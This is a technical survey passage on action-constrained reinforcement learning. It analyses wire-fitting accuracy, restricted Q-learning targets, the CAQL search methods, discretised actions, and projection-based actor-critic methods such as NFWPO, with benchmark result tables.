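Whether the chosen action is good depends on how closely the fitted function $f$ matches the true Q-function. If the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every action, $\hat a$ is the maximum of $f$ and $a^*$ the truly best action, then

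$$Q(\hat a)\ge f(\hat a)-\epsilon\ge f(a^*)-\epsilon\ge Q(a^*)-2\epsilon.$$

The middle step is the maximum property. The other two need an accurate fit, so it matters whether wire-fitting can achieve one.

Korkmaz and colleagues state in a proposition that for any continuous Q-function and any $\epsilon>0$, some finite set of control-points with the correct values gives an error below $\epsilon$ everywhere. In this version the weights use the plain distance instead of its square, and they state in the proof that $c=1$ is sufficient.

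The proof spreads control-points so densely that every action has one within a distance $\delta$. It then divides the control-points into those closer than $\delta$ to the action $a$ and those farther away. The near ones cause little error because their values are close to $Q(a)$. For each far point $j$, the proof compares its weight with that of the nearest point $i^*$ and derives

$$\frac{w_j(a)}{w_{i^*}(a)}\le 1+\frac{cR}{\delta}=\theta,$$

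where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $Q$. From this it concludes that all far points together have at most a share $1/\theta$ of the total weight. The conclusion does not follow. Since $\theta$ is greater than 1, the bound allows each far point to have more weight than the nearest one, and the number of far points is unlimited.

The proposition is false for $c=1$ without the filter. Let $Q(a)=-|a|$ on $[-1,1]$, with control-points spread evenly and densely. At $a=1$, a control-point $\hat a_i$ between 0 and 1 lies at a distance of $1-\hat a_i$, and its value is $\hat a_i$ below the highest. These two quantities add up to 1, so the control-point at 0 has as much weight as the one at 1. The weighted average $f(1)$ is about −0.47 instead of −1, and adding more evenly spread points does not help. No other arrangement keeps the error below 0.1 everywhere either.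 To bring $f(1)$ close to −1, most control-points would have to lie near the two ends, which would make $f(0.3)$ too low.

This may be fixable with the filter. If $c=0$ and only the $k$ nearest control-points count, a fine enough grid puts all $k$ of them within $\delta$ of any action, so the output is an average of values close to $Q(a)$ and the error can be as small as desired. Q3C's settings for HalfCheetahBox are similar, with almost no smoothing and 10 of 30 points used, but 30 points are far too few for a fine grid. A ball of radius 0.5 fills so little of a six-component action space that it would take nearly 800 control-points just to have one within 0.5 of every action.

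Neither version of the statement covers the restricted tasks exactly, because both assume a continuous Q-function and void actions make it discontinuous. The theorem of Asadi and colleagues on radial basis functions has the same limitation.

The error in the proof does not affect the maximum property, which needs no assumption about accuracy. In the example with $-|a|$, the agent still chooses the best action, 0, if a control-point lies there, because the control-point values are correct by assumption. But in training, the network learns those values through the interpolated output. If the interpolation cannot match the data, the errors distort the values the agent compares.

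### Control-points outside the admissible set

Like SAVO, Q3C receives no information about the admissible set in the restricted tasks, so any control-point, including the best one, may be inadmissible. The estimator should then learn the value of the replacement action at that point, and the agent should come to prefer a different control-point, but exploration noise still produces inadmissible proposals. The published results are returns, which do not show how often the agent proposes inadmissible actions.

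Even if the agent knows the admissible set, deleting the inadmissible control-points and choosing the best of the rest, as with a list of discrete actions, can fail badly. In the earlier example with $c=0.1$, suppose only actions from −1 to 0.5 are admissible. This excludes the control-point at 0.6, and the best remaining one is −0.6, where the function has a value of 0.377. But 0.5 is also admissible and has a value of 0.968. The maximum over the admissible set lies on its boundary, between the control-points, so comparing the remaining ones cannot find it.

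The guarantee holds again if every control-point is admissible. No action has a value above $y_{\max}$, and an admissible control-point reaches it, so that point is the best admissible action according to the fitted function. This is true for a set of any shape, including one made of separate regions. The generator would have to output only admissible actions in every state, for instance by projecting each candidate onto the set. But projection would bring the zero-gradient problem into the generator, since several candidates outside a corner would project to the same action and no gradient would move them apart.

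## Tests of Q-learning that searches only the allowed actions

An agent that knows the admissible set $A(s)$ can restrict Q-learning to it. The agent maximises over $A(s)$ both when it acts and when it computes learning targets, instead of maximising over all actions and correcting the result. If its exploration also stays within the set, every action it proposes is admissible. It must still find the admissible action with the highest Q-value. Q3C does this without a search by giving the Q-function a special form, while most of the methods below keep an ordinary network and search over the actions.

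### Values under the restriction

Restricting the maximum changes the Bellman equation, so it is worth checking that Q-learning still has a well-defined answer to converge to. The restricted Bellman operator turns one estimate of the Q-function into the next:

$$(T_A Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Take two estimates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them over all states and admissible actions. For every admissible $a'$, $Q_1(s',a') \le Q_2(s',a') + D$, so the maximum of $Q_1$ exceeds that of $Q_2$ by at most $D$. The same holds with the two exchanged. The rewards cancel, which leaves

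$$\lVert T_A Q_1 - T_A Q_2 \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert .$$

Each application therefore multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$. Such an operator is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads to a single fixed point $Q_A^*$ from any starting estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, less than 1 per cent of the initial error remains after 459 applications. The argument requires bounded rewards and at least one admissible action in every state, but the admissible set can have any shape, including a non-convex one or one made of separate pieces.

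The fixed point $Q_A^*$ is also the best value that any admissible policy can achieve. If a policy always picks admissible actions, the value of its next action is at most the maximum over admissible actions, so $Q^\pi \le T_A Q^\pi$. Applying $T_A$ repeatedly preserves the inequality and gives $Q^\pi \le Q_A^*$. The policy that picks the admissible action with the highest $Q_A^*$ in every state reaches this bound.

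An imperfect search weakens the result because its errors add up over time, as the errors of a stuck actor do. If the search misses the maximum by up to $\varepsilon$ in each state, the values can settle as much as $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ too low. Fitting the targets with a neural network adds more errors, and the contraction property does not guarantee that training with a network converges.

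### Why correcting the result afterwards is not enough

It might seem simpler to find the unconstrained maximiser and project it onto the set. This can fail even with a concave Q-function and a convex set. Let

$$Q(a_1,a_2) = -(x^2 + 1.6\,xy + y^2), \qquad x = a_1 - 2,\quad y = a_2,$$

with the single restriction $a_1 \le 1$. The unconstrained maximum is at (2, 0) and has a value of 0. The closest admissible action is (1, 0), where $x = -1$, $y = 0$ and the value is −1. But with $x$ fixed at −1, the value is $-(1 - 1.6y + y^2)$, which is highest at $y = 0.8$. The best admissible action is therefore (1, 0.8), with a value of −0.36.

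Projection changes only the component that violates the limit. The term $1.6xy$ couples the two components, so reducing the first raises the best value of the second. If the coefficient of $xy$ is $c$, projection falls $c^2/4$ short of the best allowed value in this example, and it is exact only when $c$ is zero. A search inside the set avoids this loss here, because the gradient at (1, 0) still has a component of 1.6 along the boundary, and projected ascent follows it to (1, 0.8).

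Gros and colleagues make the general point with a sketch of such a case. They prove that if the learned Q-function is correct on all admissible state-action pairs, choosing the admissible action with the highest Q-value gives the optimal safe policy. Projection has a further problem if the agent trains only on safe data, because the Q-function's unrestricted maximum may then be an artefact of the network. Gros and colleagues do not measure how much projection reduces performance in practice, and their only simulation uses a policy gradient method.

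### Restricting the targets as well as the actions

A programmer can also apply the restriction correctly but in too few places. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small decision problem in which an agent chooses between two routes. The upper route leads to a second choice, between an unsafe state with a return of 3 and a safe ending with a return of 1. The lower route ends safely with a return of 2.

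| Where the restriction applies | Learned value of the upper route | Route taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | Upper | 3, through the unsafe state |
| Only when the agent acts | 3 | Upper | 1 |
| When it acts and in the targets | 1 | Lower | 2 |

An agent that filters its actions only after training stays safe, but it takes the upper route for a reward it can never collect. Restricting the maximum in the target to admissible actions corrects the value of the upper route before the agent has to choose. Gros and colleagues also require this restriction, except for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. SARSA's target uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is already admissible.

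Kalweit and colleagues extended the example with up to ten misleading routes and compared their restricted update with a penalty of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The restricted update needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one misleading route and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. This difference mostly measures the benefit of knowing the safe sets in advance, because the restricted agent is given them while the penalised agent has to visit each unsafe state to learn about it. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives a further reason why penalties are inefficient. A single observation can settle whether an action is permitted, but a penalty mixes this fixed fact into a noisy reward that the agent has to average over many trials.

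#### The lane-change experiment

The main experiment uses a deep Q-network, that is, Q-learning with a neural network and a list of discrete actions. The network decides when a simulated car on a motorway keeps its lane, moves left or moves right. A separate controller handles speed and distance. The reward depends only on how close the car is to its desired speed, and three constraints determine the admissible manoeuvres:

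- a lane change must be safe according to a simple prediction of the traffic, and the car must stay on the road;
- the car must move right when it has a gap of at least ten seconds ahead in both its own lane and the one to the right;
- the car may make at most two lane changes within ten seconds.

These rules can conflict, for instance when the car should move right but cannot do so safely. The admissible set would then be empty, so Kalweit and colleagues give priority to safety.

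All agents learned from the same 500,000 stored transitions, with ten training runs each, and drove among 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent with restricted targets was the only one to satisfy all constraints at every step, and it also drove fast. Agents trained with penalties in the reward or in the loss either drove slowly or often broke the lane rules, although Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 settings for each type and gave both types a safety filter. The agent that applied the constraints only after training did not change lanes in any run, possibly because its unrestricted policy changed lanes so often that the predicted number of changes ruled out every lane change.

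In another test, the restricted agent learned from about 20,000 transitions recorded in real German motorway traffic. In simulations with up to 40 vehicles on the road, it drove as well as the agent trained on simulated data, but their performance differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

The contraction argument covers the Q-update directly when the set $A(s)$ is fixed. The limit on lane changes does not quite fit this argument, because the agent applies the limit by predicting how many lane changes its own policy will make, so the admissible set changes as the policy changes. Kalweit and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised procedure that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, and they leave further theory to later work.

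Masks on Q-values are common in such driving systems. *DRNet* (2023), another lane-changing method, assigns a weight of 1 to safe manoeuvres and 0 to potentially dangerous ones and applies the weights before taking the maximum. If a program multiplies Q-values by these weights, a dangerous action gets a value of 0 and ranks above a safe action worth −3. Setting the masked values to minus infinity avoids this.

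### Three ways to search a continuous set

With three manoeuvres, the agent can find the restricted maximum by comparing at most three numbers. In a continuous set, it needs a search procedure. *CAQL* (continuous action Q-learning; Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) compared three such procedures within the same algorithm.

#### Cross-entropy search

For one state, the cross-entropy method works as follows.

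1. Draw a batch of actions from a broad distribution, usually a Gaussian.
2. Compute the Q-value of each action and keep the best few.
3. Fit a new Gaussian to the actions kept.
4. Repeat until the distribution hardly changes or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.

The method needs no gradients, and to keep its actions admissible it only needs a test that rejects inadmissible samples. Whether it finds the highest peak depends on what fraction of the samples it keeps. In the earlier two-peak example, with a peak of 0.4 at −0.6 and one of 1.0 at 0.6, suppose the first batch is large and evenly spread. If the method keeps the best tenth of the samples, they all lie within 0.1 of the higher peak, so the next Gaussian is narrow and centred near that peak. If it keeps the best half instead, they include samples from both peaks, and the next Gaussian is centred at about 0.05, in the valley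 between them.

Like sampling near an actor, the method becomes less reliable as the number of action components grows. With six components, a batch of 64 random actions has only an 8 per cent chance of including one in the earlier ball of radius 0.5. Running the search at every step is also slow. Lim and colleagues found that their actor, which spreads the search over training, did at least as well as a fresh search at every step and needed less computation.

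#### Gradient ascent in each state

The agent can also run gradient ascent separately in each state, starting from a seed action and continuing until the value stops improving. If the admissible set is a box, clipping keeps the action inside it. The search uses the same gradient as an actor's update but changes the action directly instead of a network's weights, so adjusting the action in one state cannot affect the action chosen in another.

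This search is still local, so a seed in the wrong basin leads to the lower peak. With a new seed for each search, a later search may start in the right basin, whereas an actor starts each update from its previous output. Lim and colleagues suggest using the actor's output as the seed, which saves steps but keeps the search in the actor's basin.

#### Mixed-integer programming

The third method finds the global maximum of a neural network, provided that the network uses rectified linear units. A neuron of this type computes a weighted sum $u = w^\top x + b$ of its inputs and outputs $z = \max(0,u)$. The network is therefore made of linear pieces, and each neuron has only two modes, off and on. A binary variable $\zeta$ represents the mode, and four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

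$$z \ge u, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le u - M^-(1-\zeta), \qquad z \le M^+\zeta, \qquad \zeta \in \{0,1\}.$$

$M^-$ and $M^+$ are the lowest and highest values that $u$ can take. Suppose they are −3 and 5. If $u = 2$, then $\zeta = 0$ would require $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 2$, which is impossible. So $\zeta = 1$, and the inequalities force $z = 2$. If $u = -1$, then $\zeta = 1$ would require $z \le -1$ and $z \ge 0$, which is also impossible, so $\zeta = 0$ and $z = 0$.

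Ryu and colleagues write these inequalities for every neuron, fix the state and search for the action that maximises the network's output. Because the output is linear in the last layer of neurons, this is a mixed-integer programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers first let each $\zeta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper limit on the output for a group of on-off combinations. If this limit is below the value of an action already found, the solver discards the group.

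The method suits constrained problems because linear constraints on the action can go straight into the programme. Even a gap needs only one more binary variable $\delta$. For the motor with safe torques [0, 2] and [3, 5], the condition is

$$3\delta \le a \le 2 + 3\delta .$$

This gives the lower range when $\delta = 0$ and the upper range when $\delta = 1$, so the solver compares the best torques in both. Later researchers have applied mixed-integer Q-learning to energy systems and inventory control.

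The guarantee is expensive. A network with 48 neurons has $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, on-off combinations, and the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the number of neurons. These are the median times for one search on HalfCheetah with actions between −0.5 and 0.5:

| Search | Median time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.093 ms | A peak, usually near the seed |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.296 ms | Often a high peak, without a guarantee |
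| Mixed-integer programming | 263 ms | The network's maximum, within the solver's tolerance |

At 263 ms each, solving the 64 problems of one training batch one after another would take 17 seconds.

### Results of CAQL

CAQL is now mainly of historical interest, but its three versions are still useful to compare because they differ only in how they search the allowed actions. Ryu and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks from six simulated environments. Two tasks used the default action range, and the others narrowed it, for example from ±1 to ±0.5, to imitate safety limits. All figures are mean final returns over ten training runs, using each algorithm's best setting.

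| Task and action range | Mixed-integer | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum ±2 (default) | −143 | −146 | −145 | −146 | −142 | −163 |
| Hopper ±0.5 | 412 | 342 | 343 | 295 | 280 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah ±0.5 | 719 | 736 | 687 | 456 | 214 | 615 |
| Ant ±0.25 | 413 | 443 | 451 | 444 | 472 | 399 |
| Humanoid ±0.1 | 406 | 432 | 397 | 494 | 353 | 456 |
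| Humanoid ±0.25 | 460 | 623 | 530 | 582 | 348 | 447 |

The best version of CAQL beat DDPG, TD3 and SAC on 11 of the 14 tasks. Some of the margins were tiny. On Walker2D with a range of ±0.25, CAQL scored 285.6 and SAC 284.0, while single runs typically differed by about 100. TD3 did best on Ant with a range of ±0.25 and on the default pendulum, where all versions of CAQL were within about three points of it. DDPG did best on Humanoid with a range of ±0.1.

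More surprisingly, gradient ascent beat all three actor-critic methods on more tasks (11) than mixed-integer programming (nine) or the cross-entropy method (eight) did. On HalfCheetah ±0.5, gradient ascent and mixed-integer programming scored a quarter of a standard error apart, and both scored more than 500 points higher than TD3. If TD3 had failed there because gradients find only local maxima, gradient ascent in each state should have failed too, since it is also a local search.

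#### What may be wrong with the actor

The results suggest that the problem may be the trained actor rather than the use of gradients. The actor is a single network that has to output a good action in every state while the critic keeps changing, whereas gradient ascent starts afresh in each state with the current critic. More thorough search also helped in an ablation on tasks with full action ranges, where cutting gradient ascent from 200 steps to one reduced the return from 838 to 729 on HalfCheetah and from 690 to 500 on Humanoid.

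CAQL does not dispense with a trained network for choosing actions, however. Because an exact search takes too long at every step, Ryu and colleagues train an action function $\pi_w$ to approximate the best action, and they use it both to collect data and to evaluate the agent. Its loss for a state $s$ is the squared shortfall $(q^* - Q(s,\pi_w(s)))^2$, where $q^*$ is the value the search found. The training step is proportional to

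$$\big(q^* - Q(s,\pi_w(s))\big)\;\nabla_w \pi_w(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_w(s)} .$$

This is the ordinary actor update multiplied by the shortfall. It gives more weight to states in which the action function's choice is far below the best value, which may help. But the loss uses only the value of the better action, not its location. At a lower peak the gradient is zero, so the step is zero even if the solver has found a much better action elsewhere.

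The evaluated agent can therefore get stuck just as an actor can, and its advantage probably comes largely from better learning targets. Evaluating the same trained critic with the solver instead of the action function would show how much return the action function loses.

Training the actor by following the critic's gradient does not fully explain TD3's low score on HalfCheetah ±0.5, because DDPG trains its actor the same way and scored 456, more than twice as much. Something else in TD3, such as its target noise or its use of the lower of two critics' estimates, must have contributed. The published settings also list two decay rates for CAQL's exploration noise but only one for DDPG and TD3, so CAQL's best setting was chosen from more options.

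#### Limits of the test

All the restricted ranges are boxes centred on zero. An actor that scales its output to the limits can represent these boxes exactly, and narrowing the range then has the same effect as fitting weaker motors. The tasks contain no forbidden bands, limits on sums or separate regions, the constraints for which mixed-integer programming should have its greatest advantage. Results on these tasks also provide little evidence about how the method would handle the hidden gaps in the tasks used to test SAVO.

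To keep the solver's work manageable, Ryu and colleagues also cut the episodes from 1,000 steps to 200 and used a network with only 32 and 16 neurons in its two hidden layers. The shorter episodes don't penalise a policy that makes the robot fall after step 200. The small network may explain why exact maximisation sometimes did worse than gradient ascent. On Humanoid ±0.25, it scored 163 points lower, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the network could not represent the Q-function accurately there, so an exact search found the network's errors more efficiently.

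A repeat of the comparison used 1,000-step episodes and much larger networks, with gradient ascent as the only search method. Gradient ascent matched or beat the best actor-critic method except on Hopper ±0.25, where SAC came first but its results varied widely between runs. These results strengthen the case for searching in each state, but not the case for exact maximisation.

Ryu and colleagues also tried to speed up the search. Their most useful change was to start training with a loose tolerance, since the critic is inaccurate then anyway, and tighten it later. On HalfCheetah ±0.5, this cut the solver's median time from 263 to 119 ms, and the return rose from 719 to 765. A cruder shortcut, replacing every search with a quickly computed upper bound on the Q-value, roughly halved the return on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with full action ranges.

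### Discretised actions

Dividing each action component into a few levels, or bins, means the restricted maximum can again be found by comparing a short list of actions. Gaps in the allowed set cause no difficulty, and the contraction argument applies to the reduced list. But binning reduces precision. With levels every 0.5 newton-metres, the motor's agent has to use 3 if the best torque is 3.2, and it cannot use a narrow safe range that falls between two levels.

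The number of combinations used to limit this approach to a few components. Decoupled Q-networks get around it by giving each component $i$ its own Q-function and averaging them:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} Q_i(s,a_i).$$

The agent can then choose the best level of each component separately. With 12 components and nine levels each, it compares 108 numbers instead of 282 billion combinations.

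*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) reports results for this design. SGQN starts with three levels per action component, adds levels next to those with high values, up to a total of nine, and removes levels with low values. A mask excludes inactive levels from both the agent's choices and the maximum in the target, as an admissibility constraint would require. On eight standard control tasks with 2 to 12 action components, SGQN had the highest mean return on four, came within 1.1 per cent of the best method on three and was 3.4 per cent behind it on the last.

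The selective grid did not explain SGQN's performance. The growth rule eventually activated every candidate level, and turning off the removal of levels changed the return by at most 1.1 per cent. Starting with few levels did matter, because some runs collapsed when all nine were available from the beginning. The main comparison is also uneven, because SGQN updated its network after every environment step, while two of the closest baselines, both earlier decoupled methods, updated theirs only every eight steps.

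SGQN shows that Q-learning with masked levels can train well on tasks with up to 12 components, but it does not test admissibility. Its mask is the same in every state and controls only the resolution, and the two extreme levels and the middle one always stay active. A mask for safety would need to depend on the state and be able to remove any level.

#### Limits that couple components

Masks on separate components can express only sets in which each component has its own list of allowed values, independent of the others. Suppose two motors can each apply 0, 1 or 2 units of torque and their sum may not exceed 2. No single level is forbidden, since each occurs in some admissible pair. Suppose also that the Q-value is the sum of one term per motor, and that levels 0, 1 and 2 contribute 0, 3 and 4 for either motor. Choosing the best level for each gives (2, 2), which is inadmissible. If the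 agent picks the first motor's level and then restricts the second, it gets (2, 0), which totals 4, while (1, 1) totals 6. The agent has to search over pairs again, although the sum form still makes this easier than for a general Q-function.

The sum form can also miss the interactions that determine the best admissible action. It cannot represent the term $1.6xy$ in the earlier projection example. When it is fitted to samples spread evenly around the peak at (2, 0), it drops this term, and its maximum over the admissible actions is (1, 0), the same poor action that projection gives. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, that independent choices across components and time steps caused more trouble than the limited precision of the bins in robots that learn from demonstrations.

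#### Coarse-to-fine search

*Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses the precision problem with a coarse-to-fine Q-network (CQN). The agent divides the range of a component into a few intervals, picks the one with the highest Q-value, divides that interval again and repeats. With five intervals and three rounds, it distinguishes 125 actions per component by comparing 15 Q-values. According to *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the network receives the centre of the previously chosen interval in each round to identify the part of the range being divided. Nooranbakht and colleagues point out that the agent cannot correct a wrong choice made in an early round.

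Removing forbidden actions is harder here than with a fixed list, because a coarse interval may contain both allowed and forbidden actions. If the motor's range from 0 to 5 is split into three equal intervals, the middle one runs from 1.67 to 3.33. Its centre, 2.5, is forbidden, but both ends are allowed. A program that tests only the centre would discard the whole interval, including the best torque if that is 3.2. It should instead keep every interval that contains an allowed action and remove the forbidden parts in later rounds. The value of a coarse interval should also reflect the best allowed action inside it, or the agent may never search that interval.

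These rules follow from the restricted Bellman operator, but there seem to be no experiments that apply them to coarse-to-fine Q-learning. The 2026 results for SGQN therefore support discretisation as a general method of control. Direct evidence for restricting both actions and targets still comes mainly from experiments with small sets of discrete actions, such as the lane-change experiment.

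## Comparisons of actor-critic methods that move actions into a known set

Searching the admissible set in every state takes time, and an exact search can be far too slow for a robot that needs a command every few milliseconds. Actor-critic methods for action-constrained reinforcement learning keep a trained actor, which outputs an action in one pass, and add a step that moves this action into the known set $A(s)$. The methods differ mainly in how the actor learns despite that step. Most aim to restore a missing gradient or save computing time, but a restored gradient can still lead to a poor local maximum.

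### Projection, optimisation layers and penalties

The simplest method keeps the projection outside the learning loop. The environment executes the projected action, but the actor still updates as in ordinary TD3, following the critic's gradient at the proposed action. The designer only has to decide whether to train the critic on executed or proposed actions.

OptLayer (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2018) moves the projection into the actor. The network's last layer solves the quadratic programme, so its output is already admissible. The actor's update passes through the projection's Jacobian, which causes the zero-gradient problem. Training is also slow, because every update solves and differentiates one programme for each state in the batch.

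A penalty on the proposed action can supply the missing direction. For linear constraints $Ca \le b$, with the rows of $C$ scaled to length one, Kasaura and colleagues use

$$\big\lVert \max(Ca - b,\, 0) \big\rVert ,$$

which is zero for every admissible action and grows with the violation. In the earlier two-component box, a proposal of (1.4, 1.2) violates its limits by 0.4 and 0.2, so the penalty is 0.45. Its gradient points straight back to the corner (1, 1), the direction that the projection's Jacobian deletes. Once the proposal reaches the box, the penalty vanishes and the critic's ordinary gradient takes over.

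The penalty can be added to the actor's loss, where it affects the actor's gradient directly, or subtracted from the reward, in which case the critic must learn it before it affects the actor. With a deterministic actor, neither version changes which executed action is best, because the agent can always propose that action itself and incur no penalty. But with a stochastic actor, if the best action lies on the boundary of the set, part of the distribution around it falls outside, so the penalty moves the mean inwards.

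### What the critic learns outside the set

Suppose a motor's admissible torques run from 0 to 2 newton-metres, and a torque $a$ has value $Q(a) = -(a-1.5)^2$. The actor proposes 2.8, and the motor applies 2, which has value −0.25.

If the replay buffer stores the executed torque, the critic gets correct data for a torque of 2 but none for 2.8, so its slope at 2.8 is an extrapolation. If that slope is negative, the actor returns to the admissible range. If it is positive, the actor outputs even higher torques, but the motor keeps applying 2, so no new data correct the critic's estimate at the torques the actor outputs.

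If the buffer stores the proposed torque, the critic learns that 2.4, 2.8 and 3.5 are all worth −0.25. New data now correct any false slope to zero, which recreates the zero-gradient problem.

The penalty weight needed to bring the actor back into the admissible set therefore depends on how the critic was trained. Any positive weight is enough if the critic has learned the flat values of proposals. But if the critic trains on executed torques and has a false slope of +3 at 2.8, the weight must exceed 3, and the designer does not know the slope in advance.

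Storing executed actions keeps old data valid if the constraint changes. For example, if engineers lower the torque limit from 2 to 1.8, the old data about a torque of 2 still describe the motor correctly. A stored proposal of 2.8 would be paired with the result of applying 2, although the motor would now apply 1.8.

Storing executed actions is also safe if the algorithm evaluates the critic only at admissible actions. Optimisation layers and the Frank-Wolfe method described below both do this.

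### Rescaling towards an interior point

The correction does not have to pick the closest admissible action. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the actor can learn to adjust its proposals to any mapping, provided that the mapping reaches every admissible action and has useful gradients. Their α-projection chooses a point $c$ inside the set and moves an inadmissible proposal $u$ along the straight line towards $c$ until it becomes admissible:

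$$a = c + \alpha\,(u - c), \qquad \alpha = \min\Big(1,\; \min_i \frac{b_i - C_i c}{C_i (u - c)}\Big).$$

The inner minimum is over the constraints $C_i a \le b_i$ that get closer to being violated as $a$ moves from $c$ to $u$. The formula replaces the solver, and ordinary automatic differentiation computes its gradient.

The point $c$ must lie in the interior of the set. If it lay on a flat side, all proposals beyond that side would map to $c$, and their gradients would vanish. Shah and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, which a linear programme can find. In their airport screening problem the set is fixed, so they compute the centre once. Kasaura and colleagues need a new centre for each state and store it in the replay buffer for reuse.

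In the box with limits of ±1 and its centre at 0, α-projection maps the proposal (1.4, 1.2) to (1, 0.86), whereas ordinary projection maps it to the corner (1, 1). For the earlier value function with its peak at (0.2, −0.4), the gradient with respect to the proposal is zero under ordinary projection but about (1.54, −1.80) under α-projection. Following this gradient moves the executed action down the side of the box to (1, −0.4), where the value is −0.64. The action stops there because all proposals outside the box on the same line from the centre give the same executed action, so the gradient has no component along that line and cannot move the action inwards. With a single action component, α-projection is the same as ordinary clipping, and the gradient is zero whenever the proposal is outside the limits.

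Radial squashing, a variant by Kasaura and colleagues, fixes this by shrinking all proposals smoothly:

$$a = c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert u-c\rVert}{\lVert v-c\rVert}\right)(v-c),$$

where $v$ is the point at which the line from $c$ through $u$ leaves the set. The proposal (1.4, 1.2) becomes (0.89, 0.76), and the gradient along the line keeps 22 per cent of its strength, so the actor can reach a peak inside the set. The effect weakens with distance. For a proposal three times as far from the centre as the boundary, only 1 per cent remains. The mapping also never quite reaches the boundary, which costs a little when the best action lies there.

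Shah and colleagues did not compare these mappings in their experiments. Their agent reduced passenger delays by 25 per cent on average relative to earlier screening plans, but those plans were fixed for a whole time window, so the result mainly shows the benefit of reacting to arrivals.

### Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection by turning the actor's update into a regression. Their algorithm, NFWPO, chooses a better admissible action and then trains the actor to output it.

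1. The actor proposes $u = \mu_\phi(s)$, and a solver projects it to $p = P(u)$.
2. The critic supplies its gradient at $p$, $g = \nabla_a Q(s,a)|_{a=p}$.
3. A solver finds the admissible action that lies farthest in the direction of the gradient, $c = \arg\max_{z \in A(s)} \langle z, g\rangle$.
4. The target is a point a small way from $p$ to $c$: $\tilde a = p + \alpha\,(c - p)$.
5. The actor takes a step that reduces the squared error $\lVert \mu_\phi(s) - \tilde a\rVert^2$.

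The algorithm treats $\tilde a$ as a fixed number in the last step, as it would treat a label in supervised learning. The gradient of the loss is

$$2\,\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(s)\,\big(\mu_\phi(s) - \tilde a\big),$$

which contains neither the projection's Jacobian nor the critic's gradient at an inadmissible action.

The proposal (1.4, 1.2) from earlier projects to the corner (1, 1), where the critic's gradient is (−1.6, −2.8). The admissible action farthest in that direction is the opposite corner, (−1, −1). With $\alpha = 0.05$ the target is (0.9, 0.9), and the actor moves towards it from (1.4, 1.2), whereas an optimisation layer would have left the actor where it was.

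The regression also replaces the penalty, because the squared error includes the distance back to the set whenever the proposal is inadmissible. In the simulated HalfCheetah with total joint power capped at 20, $\sum_i |\omega_i a_i| \le 20$, 3 per cent of NFWPO's proposals violated the cap, compared with more than 75 per cent for SAC and PPO with projection.

The drawback of a fixed $\alpha$ is that the target's distance from $p$ does not shrink near a peak, because it depends on the size of the set and not on the size of the gradient. The tabular version instead makes the step proportional to the remaining improvement, and Lin and colleagues prove that it converges.

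NFWPO had the highest mean return in every comparison, with five runs per task. On HalfCheetah its mean return was 6,513, compared with 4,874 for SAC with projection, 3,065 for DDPG with a penalty in the reward, 2,747 for DDPG with projection and 1,399 for DDPG with OptLayer. In a simulated communication network, where the total traffic on each link must stay below its capacity, NFWPO's mean return was 13,771, compared with 9,010 for the penalty method and less than 1,700 for both plain projection and OptLayer. The plain DDPG baseline trained its critic on executed actions but followed the gradient at proposed actions outside the set, so part of NFWPO's advantage may be due to the baseline's poor choice of which action to store.

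### The 2023 robotics benchmark

Kasaura and colleagues tested that possibility, among others. They compared 13 variants of TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots with 12 constraints, plus one task with only the usual box constraint. The 12 constraints limit joint power, the combined size of the torques, or both, and the resulting sets are all convex. They trained each variant ten times, for 300,000 steps per run on Reacher, a two-joint arm, and one million on the other robots.

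The table shows mean returns for five of the tasks. The Hopper and second Walker tasks combine a power cap of 10 with a torque limit that depends on the joint angles. The first Walker task counts only joints that add energy.

| Method | Reacher, torque disc | HalfCheetah, power | Hopper, power and torque | Walker, power | Walker, power and torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic on executed actions | −4.7 | 6,062 | 987 | 1,479 | 856 |
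| The same with penalty | 9.9 | 6,759 | 2,245 | 4,694 | 931 |
| TD3, critic on proposed actions | 17.8 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 4,460 | 3,959 |
| The same with penalty | 19.7 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,898 | 4,102 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 19.7 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 4,454 | 3,408 |
| TD3 with α-projection | 18.5 | 9,165 | 3,260 | 4,071 | 3,377 |
| TD3 with radial squashing | 18.8 | 8,736 | 3,251 | 4,341 | 3,467 |
| SAC, critic on proposed actions, with penalty | 19.5 | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,595 | 4,127 |

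Storing proposed rather than executed actions made more difference than any specialised method. In the last Walker task it raised the return from 856 to 3,959, and none of the more elaborate TD3 variants did as well. Adding a penalty to the critic trained on executed actions helped greatly in some tasks but hardly at all in this Walker task, which fits the argument that the penalty has to outweigh an unknown slope.

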